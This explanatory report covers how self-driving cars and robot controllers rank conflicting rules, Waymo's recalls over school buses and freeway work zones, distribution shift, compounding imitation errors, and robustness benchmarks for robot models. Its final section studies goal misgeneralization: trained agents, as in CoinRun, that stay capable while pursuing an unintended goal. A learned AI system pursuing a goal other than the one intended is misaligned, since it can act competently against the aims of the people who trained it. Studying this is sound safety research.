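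Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums, but only among rules of equal rank. In another test, they changed one weight in such a sum, and the planner chose a different path for a lane change near a junction. Their cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. Many rules would then share a rank, so weights could still decide many conflicts.

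Someone must also choose the order. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regarded all other priorities between groups as open to discussion. They argued that the priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulations that follow a public debate, rather than by engineers.

### When every option breaks a rule

A planner that treats its rules as hard limits cannot choose when every option breaks one. Under a rulebook, no option counts as impossible, so the planner must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option", as Censi and colleagues put it. It compares how badly each option violates the top rule and picks the one that violates it least.

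Ranking rules by priority works only if each rule's score measures how bad a violation is. Suppose a car can no longer avoid hitting a cyclist. It can brake gently and hit the cyclist at 50 km/h, or brake hard and hit the cyclist at 20 km/h. If the collision rule gives every collision a score of 1, the two options tie, and the car will brake gently to satisfy a lower-ranked rule about passenger comfort. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring such a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the violation score would be roughly six times as high at 50 km/h as at 20 km/h.

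They also tested an unavoidable crash. The planner received a false report that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 m to stop. When the team scored every collision by impact speed, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When they instead ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

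Under the second ranking, the planner chose a path with a faster impact but less blame. It had the same information both times, so the difference came entirely from how people had ranked the rules. These tests show that the order controls the planned path, but they cover only a handful of scenes from the company that developed the method. They don't show whether ranked rules lead to fewer crashes than weighted costs.

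### How a new predictor can change the winner

In a hypothetical example, a car has stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. The developers have set the penalty for passing the bus at 5. The car should also avoid blocking buses, so the penalty for waiting is 8 times the estimated chance that the car is in the bus's way. The developers then replace the prediction model that supplies this estimate.

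| | Estimated chance of blocking the bus | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictor | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5 | The car waits |
| New predictor | 0.7 | 5.6 | 5 | The car drives on |

The result changes because the estimate has crossed 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, even though nobody has edited a goal or a weight. If the old predictor never went above 0.4 in such scenes, the car would have waited in every test, and a penalty of 5 would have looked high enough. The new predictor may even be more accurate across all traffic, so testing it alone could show an improvement.

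Raising the cost of passing to 9 would prevent this failure, because the risk of blocking the bus can add at most 8 to the cost of waiting. Other costs could still make waiting cost more than passing. With an estimate of 0.9, the risk of blocking the bus adds 7.2, and another 2 for delaying the traffic behind would bring the total to 9.2.

If a strict priority order ranked staying stopped above keeping out of the bus's way, the car would stay stopped whatever the predictor reported. It would also stay stopped if an ambulance came up behind it, unless the developers had ranked that case separately. But if the perception software mistakenly reported that the bus had switched off its lights, the rule about stopped buses would no longer apply and the car could drive on.

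### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A similar sequence of events took place in Waymo's robotaxis in 2025. Waymo described them in a recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The features for giving way to priority vehicles had been in the software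 for some time before the release without causing this problem.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found the event by collecting and analyzing data from cars in service, and later identified it as the first known case.

The incident that led to the investigation happened in Atlanta on the same date, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It crossed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on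 17 October after media reports of the incident.

That month, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events, traced the behaviour to the software and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing information including how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and that no collisions had occurred.

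Waymo also said that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. This reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. In one incident recorded by the Austin, Texas, school district, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

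In the filing, Waymo says that a change in prediction led an existing goal to override the need to stay stopped. Waymo did not disclose whether its planner adds up penalties, follows a ranking or learned its priorities from data. The mechanism in the invented example would produce the reported behaviour, but a ranked planner could too. If keeping out of the way of priority vehicles ranked above staying stopped, the ranking would cause no harm until the new predictor began predicting that the car was in the way.

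Waymo said its updated system would no longer prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stationary for a school bus. If the fix works that way, it should be more durable than going back to the old predictor, because the next new predictor could raise the estimate again. However, it would help only where this conflict was the cause.

### The incidents after the fix

The Austin school district soon reported more violations. According to Transport Topics, the district wrote to NHTSA that five of its first 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo gave assurances about software updates. Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars with the old software. The district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school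 buses*, and 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These totals are hard to compare with Waymo's 12 citations, because Waymo included only those it had linked to this one behaviour.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

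Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied, "We have made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses", and said it had received no citations since March. It also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The fact that most incidents came after a certain date doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent per encounter with a bus. The lack of citations doesn't mean there were no violations, since Waymo's first known case led to no citation.

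At least one of the later incidents may have had a different cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a school bus in Austin in 2026. After receiving help from a human operator in Michigan, the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. If the operator's input led the car to go, that input conflicted with a traffic rule, and changing the priority given to other vehicles' progress wouldn't necessarily prevent such a conflict.

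In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that could help distinguish between these causes. The request covered the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant may decide that a car can pass a stopped bus. For each incident, NHTSA also asked for a brief explanation of the decision and for video alongside displays of the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. If the display showed a prediction that the stationary bus was about to move, investigators would have reason to suspect the predictor.

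### Freeway work zones

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo named two possible causes for a second group of incidents but did not say how much each contributed.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed these events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both.

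Such events can happen because a car ranks its priorities wrongly or because it has incorrect information about the road, such as when it misses a closure. By Waymo's account, incorrect information caused the Phoenix events. Either problem, or both, could have caused the Bay Area events.

Waymo did not name the other hazards. A slow vehicle or an object may have been ahead, and the lane beyond the cones may have looked like the safest way round it. Ranking collision avoidance above keeping to the lane would be easy to defend on an ordinary road. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, this ranking leads a car that can't stop in time to cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, though they note that the example assumes nobody else is in the way. In a work zone, the space beyond the cones may contain workers and machinery that a car at freeway speed detects too late. The same ranking would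 then send the car towards people, unless entering a closed lane itself counted as a serious collision risk.

Waymo installed its remedy between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and give them higher priority over other freeway hazards. It also reduced speed when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In a separate recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that slowing down isn't always enough, because its cars might slow without stopping for a flooded lane.

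The closed-lane incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, bringing the total to 11.

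Those three cars were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, that car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

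The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo responded that the Burlingame incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended its freeway service in other markets while it evaluated its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

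The June remedy therefore did not stop cars from entering closed lanes, but it is unclear which part of it fell short. The cars may still have failed to recognise some closures, or they may have recognised them and prioritised something else. Recordings from the 11 cars could show whether the software had registered the cones before each car drove past them. The number of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly would also matter, but a list of incidents doesn't include it.

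### Officers directing traffic

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, over intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

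Drivers generally have to obey an officer even when the traffic light conflicts. The car seems to have had this priority right, since it followed the officer at first. A plausible explanation is that the car dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, though the published account doesn't confirm this. Suppose an officer holds a car at a green light and a truck then passes between them. The cameras now accurately show a green light and no officer, so a planner that considers only what is currently visible will go.

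Ranking the officer's instruction higher wouldn't help once a truck hides the officer, because the planner is no longer comparing that instruction with the others. The software has to remember the instruction, and someone has to decide for how long. A two-second memory can expire while a slow truck is still in the way, but if the software remembers the instruction until the officer waves the car on, the car may block the junction after the officer has left. A school bus is easier to handle because it folds its stop arm and switches off its lights when the stop is over.

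## How much does performance fall when the environment changes?

Waymo's cars started passing stopped school buses after the company changed their software. A controller can also become more dangerous while its software stays the same, like the detector that missed more road users after a new cycle route opened. Weather can have the same effect. Suppose a car's perception software makes errors in 0.1 percent of scenes in clear air and 5 percent in fog. If fog makes up 1 percent of its driving, the average error rate is

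0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15 percent.

The company then expands along a coast where fog makes up 20 percent of driving. The average becomes

0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.08 percent,

about seven times as high. Engineers who ran the original tests again would still get 0.15 percent.

A controller's average loss, where loss is a number measuring how bad each error is, can also fall in a new place. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) gives a formula for the change when the controller is fixed: the change in each situation's share of the driving times the loss in that situation, added up over all situations. The average therefore rises only if, on balance, the controller handles the situations that become more common worse than those that become less common.

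A common score can improve even when performance falls. Developers often score a model that imitates human drivers by how much probability it gave to what the humans did. This score depends on both the model's errors and how unpredictable the humans are. In one calculated example from the same paper, a change of situations made the imitation worse by 0.042 nats (a unit of information), while the raw score improved by 0.065 nats. This could happen when a car moves from busy streets to open highways, because highway drivers are easier to predict.

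### A general bound on the change

For every model, the total variation distance limits how much the average can change. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the fog example, if clear and foggy scenes each look the same in both places, the event whose probability differs most is fog. Its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so the distance is 0.19.

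For any loss between 0 and 1,

|new average loss − old average loss| ≤ total variation distance.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a short proof that the average loss can change by at most the total variation distance. This distance equals the largest possible change in the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, and the loss is such a function.

Here the bound allows the error rate to rise by 19 percentage points, but it rises by only 0.93 points. It would rise by the full 19 only if the software never made an error in clear air and always made one in fog. The bound is loose because it uses no information about the particular model.

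The bound is also hard to calculate. Before a company enters a new city, it has few recordings from there, so it doesn't know the new distribution. Even plenty of recordings might not help. Suppose a new lens gives every image a faint tint that no training image had. The probability that an image has this tint goes from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate, even if the tint doesn't affect the detector. A version in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds a separate term for changes in the correct answers, such as a different law on turning right at a red light. To calculate that term, engineers need correct answers from the new place as well as images.

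A more practical approach is to measure each condition separately. The National Academies committee calls for public datasets that divide a task into scenarios, and for systems whose risk stays tolerable across a range of possible mixes of those scenarios. In the fog example, the average error rate stays between 0.1 and 5 percent whatever the share of fog, so the company can plan for the worst case without predicting how often fog will occur. This works only if the list of scenarios is complete and the error rate within each one holds steady. Fog thicker than the testers recorded would change the error rate within the fog scenario.

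### How one error leads to another

Control is harder than labelling photographs because each action affects the next input. If a car steers slightly too far left, its next camera image comes from that position. If the human drivers in its training data were rarely in that position, its next action may be worse and take it further from the situations in the data. The controller's own errors therefore cause a distribution shift, even when the road hasn't changed.

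Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

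cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε.

Here *T* is the number of steps, ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the errors were independent and each added a cost of 1 at only one step, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

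*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a simple case. Suppose the controller never recovers from its first error, so that step and every later one fail. If the first error comes at step *t*, then *T* − *t* + 1 steps fail, and the chance of this is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). Multiplying these two quantities for each step and adding up the products gives an average of about 4.9 failed steps per run. Roughly 90 percent of runs contain no error, and the others lose about half their steps on average.

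The bound of 10 covers a worse case, where all the errors come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 percent chance of an error on the first step and no chance of one later. If that error ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 10.

If fog raises the error rate from 0.001 to 0.05, as in the earlier example, the expected number of wrong steps for a controller that never recovers from an error rises from 4.9 to about 81 out of 100.

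Most controllers recover from some errors, in which case the quadratic growth need not occur. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always keep that addition to 3, the bound is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. However, ε here is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, which can't be measured from recordings of an expert.

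In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that how fast the gap between learner and expert grows with the length of a run, *T*, also depends on how the model trains. Their upper bound on the gap grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. The model must also train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, longer runs did not widen the gap once they had rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of length.

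That result applies to choices such as whether to brake, but not to a steering angle, which a model can only approximate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially for such continuous actions. A one-millimetre deviation that grew by 10 percent at each step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

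A controller that imitates an expert can destabilise even a stable system, where disturbances would die away if the controller did nothing. To prove this, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed two systems that can't be told apart using the expert's demonstrations. A smooth, deterministic controller that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. Because the systems were built for the proof, the theorem doesn't predict that a typical car will become unstable, but a low error rate on recorded driving is not enough to rule this out.

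### Robot arms in altered scenes

The most detailed measurements of performance under changed conditions come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models succeed more than 95 percent of the time, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly.

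Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark of 10,030 altered versions of these tasks, by changing seven aspects one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the models they tested, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more varied data. The last column gives success rates for the newer π0.5, as reported in *CogACT2* (2026).

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | π0.5 |
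|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 73.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 84.5 |
| All changes | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 84.4 |

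On the original tasks, π0 succeeded 94.2 percent of the time and this version of OpenVLA-OFT 97.6 percent. Both performed fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds but badly with a new camera position or starting pose. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away. The models withstood camera changes partly because a second camera, on the robot's wrist, keeps the same view when the outside camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4 percent of the camera tests.

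The good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed, so the model was barely using the instructions. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

They also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs. If one change preserves 80 percent of successes and another preserves 70 percent, the two together should preserve 56 percent if their effects are independent. The model consistently did worse under paired changes than this kind of calculation predicts. A test that varies one condition at a time will therefore overestimate how well such a model copes with combined changes, such as a moved camera in poor light.

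Zhou, Xu and colleagues found still larger drops when they moved the objects. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units (in the simulator's measure) from its usual place, and π0.5 failed completely at about twice that distance. The arm often reached for where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper on empty air. These models' success rates above 90 percent mostly reflected memorised movements.

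Newer models have narrowed the gap on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 percent on the original tasks and 87.8 percent on the altered ones, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75 and 80.03 percent for another model. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. The model in *ST-WAM* (2026) fell from 98.7 percent on LIBERO to 72.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus, while on RoboTwin 2.0, randomising the scenes lowered its score only from 93.1 to 92.5 percent. The randomised scenes may have been milder or closer to the model's training data.

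Performance still drops sharply on harder tests. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models under 22 changes made before a task began and 20 made while the robot was working. Average success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points when the changes came before the task and by 17 to 33 when they came during it. Under one change to how the robot carried out its actions, 15 of the 17 models succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, while the other two succeeded 72 and 87 percent of the time.

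The timing of a change mattered too. The model LingBot-VA succeeded 57 percent of the time when the container for the object moved before the task started, but only 29 percent when it moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, the model succeeded 6 percent of the time if the change came before the start and 61 percent if it came during the task. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found that blocking part of the view reduced success the most. Models kept an average of 33 percent of their normal success rate, compared with 48 percent when their actions were delayed.

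All these results come from simulations that count completed tasks. A robot that stops safely and one that knocks a pan off the stove both score zero, so the drops don't measure a rise in danger. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) partly separates such cases by recording the stage of a household task at which a robot fails.

There is much less evidence from physical robots. In *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a robot arm grasped objects 75 percent of the time in ordinary light and 50 percent of the time under green light. The green-light figure comes from 20 attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference.

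The results also vary between simulated experiments on the same model. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) report that OpenVLA's successes fell from 57 to 17 in 100 runs when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Oddly, the model never failed in 100 runs with altered colours, though it failed 43 times with unaltered images, so the experiments need repeating before anyone relies on the figures.

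### What this implies for vehicles

The National Academies committee describes a similar drop in performance in a physical racing drone. It learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track a little, human champions easily outflew it. The committee reports similar results from car-racing games.

The percentages from robot arms can't be assumed to hold for self-driving cars, which may be trained on millions of varied scenes and usually have several sensors and a separate planner. Cao and colleagues compared camera and lidar detectors but didn't separate the results by city or weather, so their comparison doesn't show how much performance falls when either changes.

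A useful test of how a self-driving car performs in a new city would keep the software fixed and report errors separately for each kind of road, weather and traffic. Otherwise, good results on easy streets could hide worse performance in rain. The car would also need to drive during the test, at least in simulation, because recorded images can't show how it recovers from its own errors.

### Training on more varied conditions

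The most direct remedy is to include the new conditions in the training data. In simulation, developers can vary the lighting, surfaces, camera position and objects between runs, a method called domain randomization. If the table is sometimes wood and sometimes steel, its colour no longer helps predict the right movement, so training favours cues that work on both.

Fei and colleagues used this approach to generate more than 20,000 successful demonstrations. As the table shows, further training on them raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 percent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent when the starting pose was new. This may be because a new camera position mainly changes what the scene looks like, while a new starting pose requires different movements. But *ΔWAM* reached 96.2 percent on the starting-pose tests after training on the original demonstrations.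 Its training gives extra weight to errors in the parts of its predictions that change with the robot's actions.

Fei and colleagues tested the retrained model on the same seven kinds of change they had added to its training data. Its advantage disappeared on the different set of changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where it averaged 59.2 percent under changes made before the task, compared with 59.3 percent for the version without the extra data. That test used only eight tasks, but the result suggests that varied data protect mainly against the variations someone thought to include. Simulated fog helps only if it resembles real fog, and a simulator won't produce a kind of vehicle its designers have never come across.

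Developers can also train for the worst mix of conditions instead of the average one. In the fog example, training would concentrate on fog, even if the car drove slightly worse in clear air as a result. The National Academies committee warns that a single model built to withstand every mix may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. The committee expects better results from combining robustness with adaptation during use.

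### Adding corrected mistakes

Ross and colleagues' DAgger (dataset aggregation) method collects examples of how a controller should recover from its own errors, which broader data may not include. Developers first train a model on an expert's demonstrations. They then let the model drive and ask the expert what the model should have done in each situation it reached. They add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

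If the model drifts towards the kerb, the next round of data will contain views from near the kerb, each labelled with the correct steering. The extra error then grows roughly with *uT*ε instead of *T*²ε, as long as mistakes are recoverable, some model can fit all the collected data well, and the number of rounds grows with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm. On a real road, someone has to stop the half-trained model before it hits anything. The expert can reduce the danger by taking some of the actions in early rounds.

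A simpler option is to add random noise to some of the expert's actions during demonstrations. If a small motor nudges the steering while a person drives, for example, the recordings will include the person's corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially, assuming the expert can steady the system after a disturbance. In tests with a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

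Zhang and colleagues also analysed action chunking, in which the model chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out before using new observations. This interrupts the feedback that makes errors compound, but only if the system is stable without constant correction from the model. A robot arm can be stable in this way when a conventional low-level controller holds it at each commanded position. However, the robot will react late if someone steps in front of it during a sequence.

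Corrected mistakes and noisy demonstrations train a system to handle small departures from normal behaviour in the conditions where developers collected the data. A car that has learned to return to its lane on dry asphalt may still steer wrongly on ice, where the same steering has a different effect.

### Staying close to the training data

Another approach is to steer the controller away from unfamiliar states. Developers estimate a density P(*s*, *a*), which measures how common each combination of state *s* and action *a* is in the training data, then penalise or forbid actions with a low density. If they check only the next action, the controller may take a familiar action that leads to a state where every further action is unfamiliar.

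Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes a way to look further ahead, called a Lyapunov density model. It gives each state and action a value G, which starts at −log P(*s*, *a*), so that rarer combinations have higher values. It then repeatedly applies the update

G(*s*, *a*) ← max{ −log P(*s*, *a*), min over *a*′ of G(*s*′, *a*′) },

where *s*′ is the state that the action leads to. The minimum picks the most familiar way to continue, and the maximum records the least familiar point on the whole path.

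Suppose going left has a density of 0.2, but every action available afterwards has a density of at most 0.01. Going right has a density of 0.05 and leads to a route that never falls below that. With natural logarithms, G is max{1.6, 4.6} = 4.6 for going left and 3.0 for going right. If developers set the minimum density at 0.02, the limit on G is 3.9. Checking the next action alone would allow both directions, but the Lyapunov density model rules out going left.

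Choosing the cutoff involves a trade-off. In Kang's experiment with a simulated hopping robot, a low cutoff let the robot enter states where its learned model was wrong, and it fell over, while with a high cutoff it stood still. The method did better than single-step density checks on several simulated tasks, including controlling blood glucose.

In practice, a Lyapunov density model learns from the same limited data, so it can misjudge unfamiliar states. Kang reports that a guarantee still holds despite such errors but weakens as they grow. Staying close to the data also doesn't ensure safety, since the data may include many examples of tailgating.

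The method helps most when the controller's own actions could take it somewhere unfamiliar, such as when a drone can follow a known route or fly into an unmapped canyon. It can't prevent changes that the controller doesn't cause, such as changes in the weather. If the training data contain no snow and snow covers every street, there may be no action that meets the cutoff, and the car will need another rule for what to do.

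## Can a system stay competent and pursue the wrong goal?

Some failures are obvious to anyone watching, such as a robot arm closing its gripper on empty air, but others look like skill. For example, a car that has learned to go when the car ahead goes may steer smoothly and hold its lane as it turns into the path of a motorcycle.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They define it as a failure in which a trained system still acts capably under new conditions but scores badly because it appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. They first called this an objective robustness failure and later adopted the current name, which Rohin Shah had proposed.

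In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. They count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well. In both definitions, a goal is a description of behaviour that helps predict what the system will do next, so the system doesn't have to represent the goal internally.

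In goal misgeneralization, a system can pursue the wrong goal even when the reward it was trained on is exactly right. This differs from training on a badly chosen reward, where the system scores well by doing something nobody wanted. It also differs from a planner whose written goals are wrongly ranked, because an engineer can read and reorder those goals.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

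For the test, the researchers put the coin at random places in the level. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

The agent still got the coin fairly often by bumping into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that only chose at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50 percent. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent, its score hardly changed.

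Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end without the coin. Even the 2 percent rate greatly reduced how often agents reached the end without it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

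To test whether the original agent's goal was to reach the end wall, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

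### Why training cannot separate the two goals

If the intended reward and a reward for moving right are equal in every situation that occurs in training, any behaviour earns the same total under both, so more training on the same levels can't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for environments that are ambiguous between goals.

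Koch and colleagues suggest that a system is more likely to learn an unintended goal if that goal is simpler than the intended one or offers reward more often. In practice, it is hard to predict which goal a system will learn. After training one agent to reach a yellow gem, they offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always went to the star, following colour over shape. In contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents usually followed shape more than colour.

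A system can learn the wrong goal even if that goal sometimes conflicts with the intended one in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem about goals that agree most of the time. Total reward in each situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour. A system that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training that stops once average reward is within ε of the best possible can therefore produce a system that pursues the wrong goal.

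Suppose the right and wrong goals differ in 0.5 percent of training situations, and training only gets within 1 percent of the best score. A system that pursues the wrong goal can then still score well enough. If the goals differ in 80 percent of situations after release, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the score by more than 0.5 in each of those, the average loss exceeds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since training might still find the right goal.

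### Why the usual checks can look normal

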